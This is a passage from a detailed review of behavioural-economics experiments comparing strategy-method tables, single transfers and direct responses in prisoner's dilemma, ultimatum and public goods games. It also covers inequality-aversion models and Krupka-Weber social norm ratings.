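However, both should also reduce the answers to generous partners, yet the tables and the single transfers were about the same for beliefs of 6 or more. An order effect would have to make people stingier only towards partners who gave half or less, and it isn't obvious why it would. Still, Dariel put the table first and found almost no gap with the standard layout, though in a much smaller sample. Giving half of the participants the table first would have shown whether the order mattered.

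Columbus and Böhm think that tables encourage matching because they draw attention to what the partner might give. But their participants stated what they expected from the partner immediately before choosing the single transfer, so they were already thinking about the partner's likely behaviour. If attention to beliefs encourages matching, asking about beliefs first should have made the gap between the two methods smaller than it would otherwise have been.

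It also fits poorly with one of the paper's conclusions, that reminding people of their beliefs could weaken the pull of social norms towards cooperation. The pessimists in this study had just stated their low expectations, yet they still gave more than their tables predicted. Without a group that skipped the belief question, the study can't show how much difference the reminder made, but it wasn't enough to produce matching in the single choice.

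As in the 2001 experiment, the payment rule might also have given participants a selfish reason to make a generous single transfer, if they hoped it would lead to a larger transfer from their partner's table. In this game, giving an extra euro is profitable if the partner's transfer rises by more than 50 cents, and conditional cooperators' table entries rose by about 62 cents per euro. It isn't clear that participants knew about the table when they chose their single transfer. Free riders had the most reason to exploit such a rule, but they gave 9 cents.

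### Wide belief intervals

The average belief interval was 5.38 euros wide, more than half of the possible range. A typical participant entered roughly "between 2 and 7 euros", and the analysis used the midpoint, 4.5 euros, as the expected transfer. The midpoint is a crude summary of such a wide interval, and the bonus rule can make it cruder. For someone who thinks every transfer from 0 to 10 euros is equally likely, the best interval is 5 euros wide, but its position doesn't affect the expected bonus. This person might enter 0 to 5, with a midpoint of 2.5, or 5 to 10, with a midpoint of 7.5, while holding the same belief about the partner.

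Errors like this would produce a gap at low beliefs, because some people recorded at 2 or 3 euros really expected more and so gave more than their table entry for 2 or 3. At high beliefs the gap should be negative, because some people really expected less than their midpoint. The gaps at 8 and 9 euros are negative, but they are small and mostly not significant. The errors should roughly cancel around the average belief of 4.5 euros, yet the gap there was about 2 euros. So noisy beliefs may exaggerate the gap among pessimists, but they can't account for the average gap.

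The midpoints could explain the gap only if they were generally below people's true expectations. Conditional cooperators' entries rose by 62 cents per euro of belief, so closing their gap of 1.24 euros would require true expectations about 2 euros above the midpoint. The average interval extended only 2.7 euros above its midpoint, so most people would have to have expected an amount near the top of their own interval. Wide intervals also can't explain the gap at a belief of 0, because a midpoint rounds to 0 only if the interval starts at or near zero and is no more than about 1 euro wide. People who entered such intervals were nearly certain of getting nothing, or had been careless with the sliders, and they still gave 1.91 euros more than the amount in their tables.

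Columbus and Böhm ran a stricter check that doesn't need a midpoint. For each person, they checked whether the single transfer fell within the range of table entries for the beliefs inside that person's interval. An exact matcher who expected 1 to 6 euros could give anything from 1 to 6 without contradicting the table. For 25.6% of participants, the single transfer fell outside the range, so no single belief within their interval could reconcile it with their table. This was slightly more common among people with low beliefs. The others may or may not have been consistent, since a wide interval allows almost any transfer.

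They also moved the assumed belief away from the midpoint, in ten steps from the bottom of the interval to the top. The contrast between the two curves remained when the belief was near the middle of the interval but disappeared towards the ends. The straightness of the table curve was less robust, because the curve bent slightly but significantly at several of the other positions. The evidence for a difference in shape is therefore weaker than the evidence for a gap.

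### Cold tables and hot choices

Columbus and Böhm argue against another explanation, that filling in a table is too detached to stir the emotions behind real decisions. If the single choice were more emotional, they say, transfers should follow beliefs more closely there, with suspicion making people stingier and trust making them more generous. Instead, single transfers hardly changed with belief over the middle of the range. They add that emotion wouldn't explain why judgements of what is appropriate differed between the methods in their second study.

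The first reply depends on the emotion. Anger and gratitude respond to the partner, but a general warmth towards the other player would raise single transfers without tying them more closely to beliefs. However, such warmth should also raise transfers at high beliefs, where the gap vanishes. Emotion is also a less likely explanation here than in comparisons with direct response, because a player who makes a single choice without knowing the partner's move hasn't yet been treated well or badly.

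### Uncertainty and the dislike of inequality

The methods would also differ even if everyone reported their beliefs perfectly. Each table entry is a response to a specified transfer by the other player, whereas someone making a single transfer has to choose without knowing the other player's. People who care about fairness might hedge against this uncertainty, and hedging might lead them to give more. We can use a standard model to work out whether it would.

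That model comes from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assume that some people dislike earning more or less than others. A player's satisfaction equals their earnings, minus *a* for every euro they are behind the other player or *b* for every euro they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt take *a* to be at least as large as *b*, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep *b* below 1, since a player with *b* = 1 would be willing to throw away a euro just to reduce their lead. They discuss prisoner's dilemmas in which players either cooperate or don't, but the model extends easily to the ten-euro game.

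In a table entry, the player knows how much the partner gives, for example 4 euros. Each euro the player gives, up to 4, costs the player 1 euro and gives the partner 2, so it reduces the player's lead by 3 euros. That reduction is worth 3b to the player, so giving is worthwhile if b is above 1/3. Each euro beyond 4 also costs 1 euro but puts the player 3 euros further behind, so the player stops at 4. Anyone with b above 1/3 therefore matches the partner exactly, and anyone with a lower b gives nothing.

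Now suppose the player doesn't know the partner's transfer and is considering whether to give slightly more than T euros. Let p be the probability that the partner gives more than T. With probability p the extra money reduces a lead, and with probability 1 − p it makes a shortfall worse. If beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible amounts, the player should keep raising T until the expected benefit per euro just covers the cost:

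3b × p − 3a × (1 − p) = 1

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + 3a) / (3(a + b)).

When a is at least as large as b, this is always more than one half, so the player gives less than the median transfer they expect from the partner.

A player's single transfer can be much smaller than their table predicts. Suppose a player with a = b = 0.6 thinks the partner is equally likely to give any amount between 0 and 8 euros. The formula gives p = 0.78. The chance that the partner gives more than T is (8 − T)/8, which equals 0.78 when T is about 1.8, so the player gives 1.8 euros as a single transfer. The table predicts 4 euros, because the player expects the partner to give 4 on average and the table entry for 4 is 4. Giving 1.8 euros instead of 4 saves the player 2.2 euros and increases the expected discomfort from inequality by only about 1.1. Players who mind being behind more give even less. If a rises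 to 1 and b stays at 0.6, the transfer falls to 1.3 euros.

This caution makes single transfers lower than those in the tables, which is the wrong direction. Dariel's uncertainty explanation implies a gap in the same direction. To reverse the result with evenly spread beliefs, b would have to exceed a by more than 2/3, so the player would have to be very uncomfortable being ahead and hardly mind being behind. Beliefs could also reverse it if they were very lopsided. With a = b = 0.6, the player would have to think there was at least a 78% chance that the partner would give more than the midpoint of the stated interval.

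The model describes these participants poorly in other ways. It allows only exact matchers and free riders, and the values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for the population would make 60% of people free riders in this game, compared with the 5% that Columbus and Böhm found. But the reason for holding back doesn't depend on those details. Giving too much to a stingy partner costs money and leaves the player behind, whereas giving too little to a generous one at least saves money. If the participants felt any of this caution, whatever made them give more in the single choice had to outweigh it, so the gap of 1.22 euros understates the strength of that influence.

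## Norm ratings for the same prisoner's dilemma

The transfers in the ten-euro game only partly fit the norm explanation. In a second study, Columbus and Böhm had people judge transfers in the same game instead of making them. If the elicitation method affects which norm comes to mind, people should approve of different transfers depending on whether they know what the partner gave.

### Paying people to agree

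Asking people whether it is appropriate to give 2 euros elicits their own opinion, perhaps adjusted to make a good impression. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), instead pay people to guess how others will answer. Participants read about a person choosing between several actions and see what each action would pay. They rate every action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenter then draws one action at random and pays a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating. The researchers score the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average the scores.

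Suppose a participant admires people who give everything away but suspects that most others find it excessive. That participant earns more on average by reporting what the others think, so the ratings should reflect a shared norm and not private opinions. This isn't guaranteed, because everyone would also earn the bonus if they all rated every action "very inappropriate". To settle on the same answer, participants need a common clue, which game theorists call a focal point. Krupka and Weber assume that the most obvious clue is a shared sense of what is proper, and their instructions mention "moral or proper social behavior". They left out a neutral rating because participants might have converged on it for reasons unrelated to norms.

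Krupka and Weber tested the method on two versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take. Giving $2 in the standard version and taking $3 in the bully version both leave the dictator with $8 and the other person with $2, but the average rating was −0.44 for giving and −0.67 for taking. The equal split got 0.87 in the standard version and 0.93 in the bully version. From these ratings, they correctly predicted that a separate group of dictators would choose the equal split more often in the bully version.

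### The ratings in Study 2

Columbus and Böhm preregistered their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data. They recruited 222 German speakers living in Germany through the online research platform Prolific. Everyone first guessed the average transfer in Study 1, using that study's sliders, and then rated what "Person A" might give to "Person B". Participants could earn one 50-cent bonus for each method by matching the most common rating.

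For the simultaneous method, the raters learned that Person A didn't know Person B's transfer, and they rated each amount from 0 to 10 euros. For the strategy method, they rated pairs of transfers, such as Person A giving 3 euros when Person B gives 2. To save the raters work, Columbus and Böhm limited both transfers in these pairs to between 0 and 5 euros, which made 36 pairs. Columbus and Böhm were mainly interested in people who expect half or less from a partner, so the main analysis leaves out 68 raters who expected more than 5 euros. Another six gave incomplete data, leaving 148 raters.

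They had four hypotheses. They expected giving 5 to get the highest average rating when Person B's transfer was unknown, and matching the transfer to get the highest rating when it was specified. They also expected that specifying the transfer, compared with leaving it unknown, would raise the rating for matching and lower the rating for giving 5.

The average ratings come from the supplement by Columbus and Böhm. The highest rating in each row is in bold, and the first row covers all 222 raters.

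| | A gives 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's transfer unknown | −0.62 | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.21 | **0.51** |
| B gives 0 | **0.70** | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| B gives 1 | −0.24 | **0.80** | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| B gives 2 | −0.57 | −0.08 | **0.83** | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| B gives 3 | −0.69 | −0.48 | −0.06 | **0.83** | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| B gives 4 | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.40 | 0.04 | **0.83** | 0.32 |
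| B gives 5 | −0.80 | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.16 | **0.89** |

(The supplement numbers the last six rows 1 to 6, but they must stand for transfers of 0 to 5, since the paper reports that matching came out highest in each.)

The first two hypotheses held. When Person B's transfer was unknown, ratings rose to 0.51 at 5 euros and then fell gradually, from 0.39 at 6 euros to 0.23 at 10. Columbus and Böhm had also predicted a second peak at 10 euros, but it didn't appear. The fall above 5 euros was small compared with the rise below it, which roughly fits their assumption that giving more than half would seem almost as appropriate as giving half.

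Matching was rated much higher than giving half, at between 0.70 and 0.89, which is similar to the ratings for the equal split in Krupka and Weber's dictator games. Giving half scored 0.51, which is closer to "somewhat appropriate" than to the top of the scale. The norm of giving half therefore seems real but fairly weak in this game, while the norm of matching a known transfer is strong.

Raters also disapproved of unreciprocated generosity. Giving 5 euros to a partner who gives nothing scored −0.46, although it costs the giver 5 euros and brings the partner 10. Columbus and Böhm describe this as a norm against egalitarianism, but some raters may have used "inappropriate" to mean "foolish". In the standard dictator game, 43% of raters called giving away all $10 very appropriate, while 26% called it very inappropriate. Still, in every comparison the Study 2 table allows, giving a certain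 amount more than the partner scored better than giving the same amount less.

The fairness norm wasn't equally clear at every belief. Among raters who expected 2, 3, 4 or 5 euros, giving 5 had the highest rating, as predicted. The nine who expected nothing preferred giving 1 or 2 (0.56) to giving 5 (0.41), and the six who expected 1 euro slightly preferred giving 7 or 8. Those groups are too small to show much, but their ratings contradict the claim in one of the paper's figure captions that giving 5 was rated highest at every belief.

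The more optimistic raters, whom the main analysis excludes, didn't favour giving half either. The 30 who expected 8 euros gave an average rating of 0.73 to transferring everything and only 0.38 to transferring 5. Perhaps people who think others give a lot also assume that others approve of it. The norm of giving half exists mainly among people who expect half or less.

### How large the shift is

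To compare the methods, Columbus and Böhm took each rater's belief and looked up that person's ratings for a partner who gives that amount. They set these against the same person's ratings for a partner whose transfer is unknown. A regression then estimated how much better or worse a transfer scored because it was 5 euros, and how much because it equalled the rater's belief. Separate estimates for the two methods are the easiest to read:

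| Effect on the rating | B's transfer unknown | B's transfer specified |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer is 5 euros | 0.36 | −0.72 |
| The transfer equals the rater's belief | −0.20 (not significant) | 0.83 |

In the joint regression, the change from the first column to the second is −1.09 for giving 5 and 1.02 for matching. Both changes are statistically significant (p < .001), so the last two hypotheses held as well. Two consecutive sentences in the paper get these signs backwards, describing the first as a stronger fairness norm under the strategy method and the second as a stronger reciprocity norm under the simultaneous method. This must be a slip, because the paper's estimates and its summary of them show the opposite.

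The −1.09 overstates the typical change for giving 5. In the regression, the effects vary with the rater's belief, so −1.09 and 1.02 describe someone who expects 0 euros, and only nine people did. The change for giving 5 shrinks by 0.19 with each additional euro expected, so for someone who expects 4 euros it is −1.09 + 4 × 0.19, or about −0.33. The change for matching depends less on belief and is still about 0.70 at 4 euros.

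The supplement includes a simpler regression that treats the shift as the same at every belief, with changes of −0.77 for giving half and 1.30 for matching. Its baseline rating is 2.91, which is impossible on a scale from −1 to 1, so it apparently uses the original ratings numbered from 1 to 4. On the −1 to 1 scale, the changes are about −0.51 and 0.87. The typical shift away from giving half is thus about half the headline figure, while the shift towards matching is nearly as large as its headline figure.

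### What differed between the rating tasks

The two rating tasks differed in the range of amounts as well as the elicitation method. When Person B's transfer was unknown, 5 was the middle of a list from 0 to 10, and when it was specified, 5 was the largest amount on offer. People often find middle options reasonable and extreme ones excessive, so the shorter list may have made giving 5 look worse. The regression doesn't remove this problem. Its degrees of freedom imply that it used only the ratings for 0 to 5 under both methods, but when the transfer was unknown, people made those ratings while looking at a list that went up to 10.

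The range of amounts can't explain why matching was rated so highly, because the highest-rated amount moved from one end of the short list to the other as Person B's transfer changed. Giving 5 got the highest rating in the table, 0.89, when Person B also gave 5, even though it was still the largest amount available. The evidence for a stronger reciprocity norm under the strategy method is therefore more secure than the evidence for a weaker fairness norm.

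A more serious difference is what Person A knows, because nobody can deliberately match an unknown transfer. Raters might apply one rule throughout, such as "match the other player if you know what they gave, and otherwise give half". Their ratings would then differ between the tasks even if the same norm was salient in both. Columbus and Böhm could reply that this rule is what they mean by different norms applying in different situations. But they argue that the strategy method shifts norms by drawing attention to beliefs, and the ratings would look the same if the shift came from whether Person A knew the transfer.

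In the simultaneous task, the raters also didn't learn what Person A expected. The regression counts a transfer as matching if it equals the rater's own belief. But a rater who expects people to give 2 euros on average has no particular reason to think that Person A expects 2 as well, or that other raters will approve of giving exactly 2. The bonus depends on agreeing with the other raters, many of whom hold other beliefs. Matching transfers could therefore hardly have received high ratings, even if everyone thought that people should give what they expect to get.

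A third rating task would have helped, in which Person A expects Person B to give 2 euros but doesn't know, since the equivalence claim is about that situation. If raters still preferred giving 5 in this task, but preferred giving 2 when Person B's transfer was specified, the difference couldn't be due to raters not knowing Person A's belief. If they preferred giving 2 in both tasks, the supposed norm shift would largely result from leaving that belief out.

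Ratings of other games show a similar split between people who move without information and people who respond. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) asked 205 people at Maastricht University to rate choices in dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and paid €8 for matching the most common answer. In a trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return.

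According to Columbus and Böhm's summary, raters favoured equal sharing in the dictator and ultimatum games and, more weakly, for the first player in the trust game. For the second player in the trust game, they thought the most appropriate return rose with the amount the first player had sent. The two players have different roles and options, and Columbus and Böhm improved on this comparison by keeping the game and the role the same. The second player in a trust game also responds to a known transfer, so the trust game ratings can't show whether attention to beliefs is enough to produce a reciprocity norm.

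Both studies used money that the players hadn't earned. Columbus and Böhm note that people may accept less equal splits when players have earned their endowments. Ratings for a game with earned money might therefore not peak at half. Columbus and Böhm also note that norms of cooperation vary between cultures.

### How reliable norm ratings are

A rating task can be confusing, especially when the instructions ask what the participant thinks but the bonus depends on what others answer. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether this matters. The study used six sets of instructions, and all 1,228 participants, from the United States, rated the standard dictator game. Four sets kept the bonus and varied how often participants read about it or whether the question asked about other people's views. The other two offered no bonus, and one asked for the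 participant's own view while the other asked for a guess at most people's view.

The ratings were nearly the same in all six. Small transfers scored differently in one experiment when the question asked about most people's views, but the difference disappeared when König-Kersting repeated the comparison with comprehension questions. Many people didn't understand the task. In the first experiment, only 52% could say afterwards whether they were supposed to give their own view or guess what others thought, and only 44% knew what their payment depended on. Requiring correct answers before the task raised both figures to 69% without significantly changing the ratings.

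That is reassuring about the wording, but it doesn't show that the bonus makes people report a shared norm instead of a private opinion. Private opinions and the shared norm are similar in the dictator game, as König-Kersting acknowledges, so participants who ignored the bonus would have given much the same ratings. A better test would use a case where most people privately disagree with what they think others approve of.

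König-Kersting also found a narrower range of average ratings, from −0.10 to 0.56, than other studies, which typically report about −0.80 to 0.90. He suspects this is because participants saw the amounts one at a time in random order instead of in a sorted list. If he is right, the display affects the ratings more than the instructions do, which makes it more plausible that the different lists in Study 2 affected its results. Contributions in Dariel's tables also depended on how she displayed the rows.

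Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated Krupka and Weber's comparison of giving and taking with 751 Americans and got the same result. For outcomes that leave the dictator with more than half of the money, participants rated taking 0.22 points below giving under Krupka and Weber's method, and 0.43 points below when they reported their own view of what was socially appropriate. About half of the people using Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first, but Huffman and colleagues mainly attribute the smaller gap to the difficulty of guessing what other people will guess.

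If the method also understates differences in the prisoner's dilemma, the true shift in Study 2 could be larger than the measured one. This holds only if the norms really differed, not if the measured difference came from the list of amounts or from what Person A knew.

Participants might also coordinate on something other than a norm. In a pair such as "B gives 3, A gives 3", raters who want to agree with each other might pick that pair as the appropriate one just because the equal numbers stand out. *Experimental methods*, a review by Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested such distractions by attaching smiling or frowning faces to the ratings. The faces made little difference when the norm was clear. They seemed to distort answers when the norm was unclear, but Fallucchi and Nosenzo couldn't reproduce that effect in a second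 study. Equal numbers also can't explain why raters in Study 2 rated generosity above stinginess among the pairs that don't match.

Charness and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a single norm dominates. When several apply, an average can hide disagreement. The 0.51 for giving half could mean that most people find it moderately appropriate, or that some find it completely appropriate and others prefer another rule. The standard deviation was also 0.51, so raters differed, but these two figures don't show whether they formed distinct groups. The review reports that even in the dictator game, people asked to describe the different views in a population came up with four or five on average. A theory about two competing norms would benefit from ratings that separate the people who hold each.

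### Whether the ratings explain the transfers

Krupka and Weber use a simple model to connect ratings with choices. A person's satisfaction from an action is the value of the money they receive plus γ times the action's norm rating, where γ measures how much they care about acting appropriately. If we count money in euros, γ is the number of euros a person would give up to raise the rating by one point.

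In the single choice, a player in the ten-euro game who expects 2 euros from the partner can raise the rating from −0.62 to 0.51, or 1.13 points, by giving 5 euros instead of nothing. This is worth the 5 euros if the player would pay at least 4.4 euros per point. In the table entry for 2, matching the partner's contribution costs 2 euros and raises the rating from −0.57 to 0.83, so it is worth doing if the player would pay at least 1.4 euros per point.

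| Euros the player would pay per point (γ) | Single transfer | Table entry for a partner who gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the player who cares most about norms behaves as Columbus and Böhm propose, giving more in the single choice. The player with γ = 3 gives less in the single choice, because matching a small transfer costs little and earns strong approval, while giving half costs a lot and earns less approval. A shift in norms can therefore produce a gap in either direction. The average single transfer of 5.94 euros in Study 1 suggests that many people either cared a lot about norms or had other reasons to give.

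The model also doesn't explain why people who expected exactly 5 euros gave about 2 euros more in the single choice than in the table. The rating for giving 5 was higher when the partner's transfer was specified as 5 than when it was unknown. The ratings therefore predict at least as much giving in the table, unless people in the single choice were drawn to amounts above 5. Columbus and Böhm can't check that with these data, because the pairs for the strategy method stopped at 5. At lower expectations, the size of the shift in ratings also doesn't follow the gap in transfers. The shift away from giving half was largest among raters with the lowest expectations, while the gap in transfers stayed fairly flat.

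The analysis treats the rating study and the transfer study as having separate samples, so Columbus and Böhm couldn't test mediation, meaning whether the method affects transfers by changing norms. If it does, people whose ratings shift more should also show a larger gap between their single transfer and their table. Separate samples do prevent people from adjusting their ratings to excuse what they have just done, though this may not be much of a danger. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings of the dictator game from dictators, recipients and outsiders and found them stable.

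Another approach would be to measure how readily people follow rules. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov did this with a task in which participants lost money by obeying a rule to wait at red traffic lights on a screen. Participants then played a repeated public goods game, with those who had waited longest grouped together and those who had waited least grouped together. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58% of their money on average. By the tenth round, the rule-followers were still contributing 64%, while the others had fallen to 29%. If a shift in norms causes the gap between single transfers and tables, the gap should be concentrated among people who wait at the lights.

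## Answering a known move and answering every possible move

When Columbus and Böhm compared tables with single transfers, they changed two things at once. Players filling in a table knew which transfer they were responding to, and they responded before anyone knew whether that response would count. The direct-response method separates these two changes. A second mover who has just seen a partner give 2 euros and one who fills in the row for 2 euros are both responding to the same transfer. If they respond differently, the reason must be that the player filling in the table answered in advance or for several cases together.

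Direct response and the strategy method both specify the other player's move, which the simultaneous method doesn't. If seeing a specific transfer reminds people of the norm of matching it, it should do so under both methods. Agreement between their results is therefore weak evidence that strategy-method tables predict what people do when they have to guess the other player's move.

### Twenty-nine comparisons

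Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a clear one and nine had mixed results. The survey reports that "no difference" was significantly more common than "difference" (p = 0.007), but this is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because the test only compares the 16 to 4 split with what tossing a coin would produce. If the methods were equivalent, a single test would show a significant difference only about one time in 20.

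Some studies were also too small to detect much of a difference. In an investment game that Meidinger and colleagues ran, 8 of 19 second movers behaved cooperatively under direct response and 5 of 19 under the strategy method. That 16-percentage-point gap isn't close to statistically significant. The survey also defines the strategy method broadly. In one of the 16 comparisons without a difference, players chose their move before learning whether the first mover had picked them as a partner. In another, people decided whether to insure their winnings, and no other player was involved.

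Still, in the games most like those in the earlier sections, the two methods mostly gave similar results. In a 2000 experiment, Brandts and Charness found no significant difference between the methods in a prisoner's dilemma or in the game of chicken. Reuben and Suetens found almost none in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a two-stage public goods game by Muller and colleagues, people contributed 23% of their money in the second stage under both methods.

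The main exception is a trust game by Casari and Cason. The first mover chose whether to pass on 10 units, which became 50 for the second mover. Second movers returned 12.6 units on average under direct response and 7.4 under the strategy method, so passing on the units was profitable on average only under direct response. Solnick ran a similar game with higher stakes and more possible amounts, and found that second movers returned about 30% under both methods. Casari and Cason suggested the stakes and the number of amounts as possible reasons for the different results.

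The survey found clear differences in four of the 13 comparisons in which people answered for at most two cases, and in none of the 16 with three or more. This is mildly reassuring about contribution tables, which have 11 or 21 rows, because one might expect a long table to distort answers more than a couple of questions would. However, two of the four experiments with clear differences let people punish each other, and that may matter more than the number of questions.

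### Hot and cold punishment

Economists often call direct response "hot" and the strategy method "cold", on the theory that an actual insult provokes more anger than a hypothetical one. Brandts and Charness found little support for this as a general rule. They judged that 22 of the 29 comparisons involved emotions. All four clear differences were among those 22, but overall their results didn't differ significantly from those of the other seven.

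The evidence for a difference between the two methods looked stronger for punishment. In an experiment by Brosig and colleagues, a first mover could make a selfish choice that left them with 10 German marks and the second mover with 7. The second mover could accept this, or pay 2 marks to reduce the first mover's earnings by 14. 42% of second movers paid under direct response, and none did under the strategy method.

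The survey has similar figures from other games:

| Response | Direct response | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a selfish choice at low cost | 42% | 0% |
| Punishing a harmful choice after a misleading message | 56% | 28% |
| Punishing a harmful choice after an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| Rejecting an unequal proposal in small ultimatum games | 44% | 30% |
| Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | 100% | 61% |

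A fifth experiment, by Falk and colleagues, used a prisoner's dilemma in groups of three. After seeing what the others had done, players could pay to reduce the others' earnings. About the same share of cooperators punished under both methods, but they punished defectors nearly twice as heavily under direct response (p = 0.018).

All five experiments therefore found more punishment in the hot condition. If the direction were random, this would happen one time in 32, which is the survey's p-value of 0.031. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test is one-sided and Brandts and Charness seem to have noticed the pattern while reviewing the studies. Brosig and colleagues also ran a version in which punishing cost 7 marks instead of 2. Punishment didn't differ between the methods in that version, perhaps because hardly anybody punished at that price.

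In the experiment with misleading messages, the strategy method roughly halved the punishment rates for both liars and honest players. But people punished liars about twice as often as honest players under both methods, so a researcher studying the effect of lying would have reached the same conclusion either way. Brandts and Charness knew of no treatment effect that appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response. They suggested that the strategy method might give a lower bound, meaning that an effect found with it would also show up in live play.

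Their survey found weaker signs of a similar pattern for rewards. Of six relevant studies, Casari and Cason's found that players returned significantly more under direct response, another found slightly more reward, and four found no difference.

### Equivalent for money, but not for every motive

Chen and Schonger's general theoretical result gives the exact conditions under which the two methods should lead to the same play. It underlies their ultimatum example from the first section, in which the responder gained satisfaction from never having agreed to a low offer.

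Suppose each player chooses a complete plan. A pair of plans leads to some ending, such as "low offer, accepted". Let U be what a player gets out of that ending in live play, counting feelings as well as money, and let V be what the same player gets out of the pair of plans under the strategy method. The methods are strategically equivalent if, for every player and every pair of plans,

V = a + b × U, with b greater than zero.

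The constants a and b can differ between players, but they must be the same for every pair of plans. The formula means that a player cares only about the ending that plans lead to, so the player must be equally happy with two plans that lead to the same ending.

Selfish players satisfy this condition, and so does anyone else whose preferences depend only on how much money each person ends up with, including people who dislike inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe. Disliking inequality can make their single choice differ from their answers in the table, but it can't make those answers differ from their direct responses.

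The condition fails when a player cares about branches of the game that nobody reaches. In a small ultimatum game from the paper, a proposer divides $4. A fair offer gives each player $2, and an unfair one gives the proposer $3 and the responder $1. The responder feels bad about having agreed to an unfair offer, even if only in a binding plan. Suppose that feeling is as bad as losing 50 cents. Under the strategy method, the relevant plans are worth the following to the proposer and the responder:

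| Responder's plan | Proposer makes the fair offer | Proposer makes the unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 2 and 1.50 | 3 and 0.50 |
| Accept only the fair offer | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

In live play, a responder who receives the unfair offer accepts it because 50 cents is better than nothing. The proposer can foresee this and therefore makes the unfair offer and keeps $3.

The strategy method adds a second equilibrium. If the responder expects a fair offer, agreeing in advance to an unfair one brings only the bad feeling, so the responder plans to refuse it. A proposer who expects that refusal makes the fair offer, because it earns $2 and the unfair one earns nothing. This second equilibrium comes entirely from the responder's payoff of 1.50 in the table. In live play that payoff would be 2, because nobody would have asked the responder about the unfair offer.

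The elicitation method can therefore also change what first movers do, if they know which method is used for the second mover. But a responder who took pride in having agreed to forgive an unfair offer would behave like a selfish one in this game, and the two methods would give the same result.

### More punishment in the cold condition

In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger report results on punishment that contradict the survey's pattern. They began with ultimatum games, in which refusing an offer is a form of punishment. In an online game over 50 cents, 92% of responders accepted the offer under direct response, compared with 72% under the strategy method. The proposers didn't know which method the responders would use, so they had no reason to adjust their offers. Only 78 people played as responders, but a laboratory experiment with 418 participants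 produced a similar result. Responders there accepted every offer of 40% of the money under direct response and significantly fewer under the strategy method.

They also pooled earlier ultimatum experiments and found acceptance rates about 20 percentage points higher under direct response than under the strategy method. That figure is uncertain because only six of the strategy-method experiments reported acceptance rates. The gap falls to 10 points when larger studies are given more weight, and it is no longer statistically significant when more frequently cited studies are given more weight.

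Their three-player prisoner's dilemma, which had 585 participants in Hamburg, is closer to the public goods games of the earlier sections. Each player started with 100 points and could contribute 20 of them to a project, which paid every player 0.6 times the total contributed. If two players contributed and one didn't, the contributors ended with 104 points each and the defector with 124.

Players could then deduct up to 21 points from each of the others, losing one point for every point they deducted. Under direct response, they saw what the others had done and then decided. Under the strategy method, they stated how many points they would deduct if both of the others had contributed, if only one had, and if neither had.

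Contributors couldn't narrow the defector's lead by deducting points. A contributor who took 10 points from the defector ended up with 94 to the defector's 114, still 20 points behind, and also fell behind the other contributor. Someone who only disliked inequality would never deduct anything, so the deductions probably reflect anger, spite or a wish to enforce a norm. In Chen and Schonger's theory, some motives of this kind can produce a difference between the methods.

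About three-quarters of the players contributed under either method, but they punished more under the strategy method. The clearest comparison covers contributors in groups with exactly one defector. Their regression implies that about 37% of them deducted points from the defector under both methods. The sizes of the deductions were very different, at least under the standard description of the game. These are the average deductions by those who deducted anything, worked out from the same set of regressions:

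| Description of the game | Direct response | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| "Group", purple background | 4.4 points | 10.8 points |
| "Team", red background | 6.8 points | 8.5 points |

The top row is almost the reverse of what Falk and colleagues found. In both experiments, the method hardly affected how many cooperators punished, but it affected how heavily they punished, in opposite directions.

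One possible explanation for the contrast is how strongly the players felt, though neither experiment tested it. Under the strategy method, players pay for a deduction only if the situation comes up, so it is cheap to commit to punishing defectors. Under direct response, players face real defectors, who can make them angry. But in the Hamburg game, 5 points were worth only 1 cent, so a defector gained very little at anyone's expense and may not have provoked much anger.

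The Hamburg result also has statistical weaknesses. Few people defected, so live play produced few chances to punish. The regressions seem to treat several deductions by the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also assume that the method adds the same amount to deductions from contributors and from defectors. This assumption makes the estimated deduction from a fellow contributor under direct response slightly negative, which is impossible.

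The bottom row of the table is part of Chen and Schonger's evidence that the two methods can produce different treatment effects. Changing one word and the background colour seems to increase deductions under direct response and reduce them under the strategy method. If so, the strategy method doesn't always give the lower bound that Brandts and Charness had hoped for. But neither effect was clearly significant alone. The difference between them was significant at the 10% level in this comparison and at the 5% level among everyone who deducted points, but it isn't significant when people who deducted nothing are included. In Chen and Schonger's laboratory ultimatum game, calling the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "responder" also seemed to have opposite effects, raising acceptance rates under direct response and lowering them under the strategy method, but the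 difference was significant only at the 10% level.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that cold questions reduce punishment. The effect depends on the game, and probably on what people are angry about and what it costs them to show it.

### Eight thousand players online

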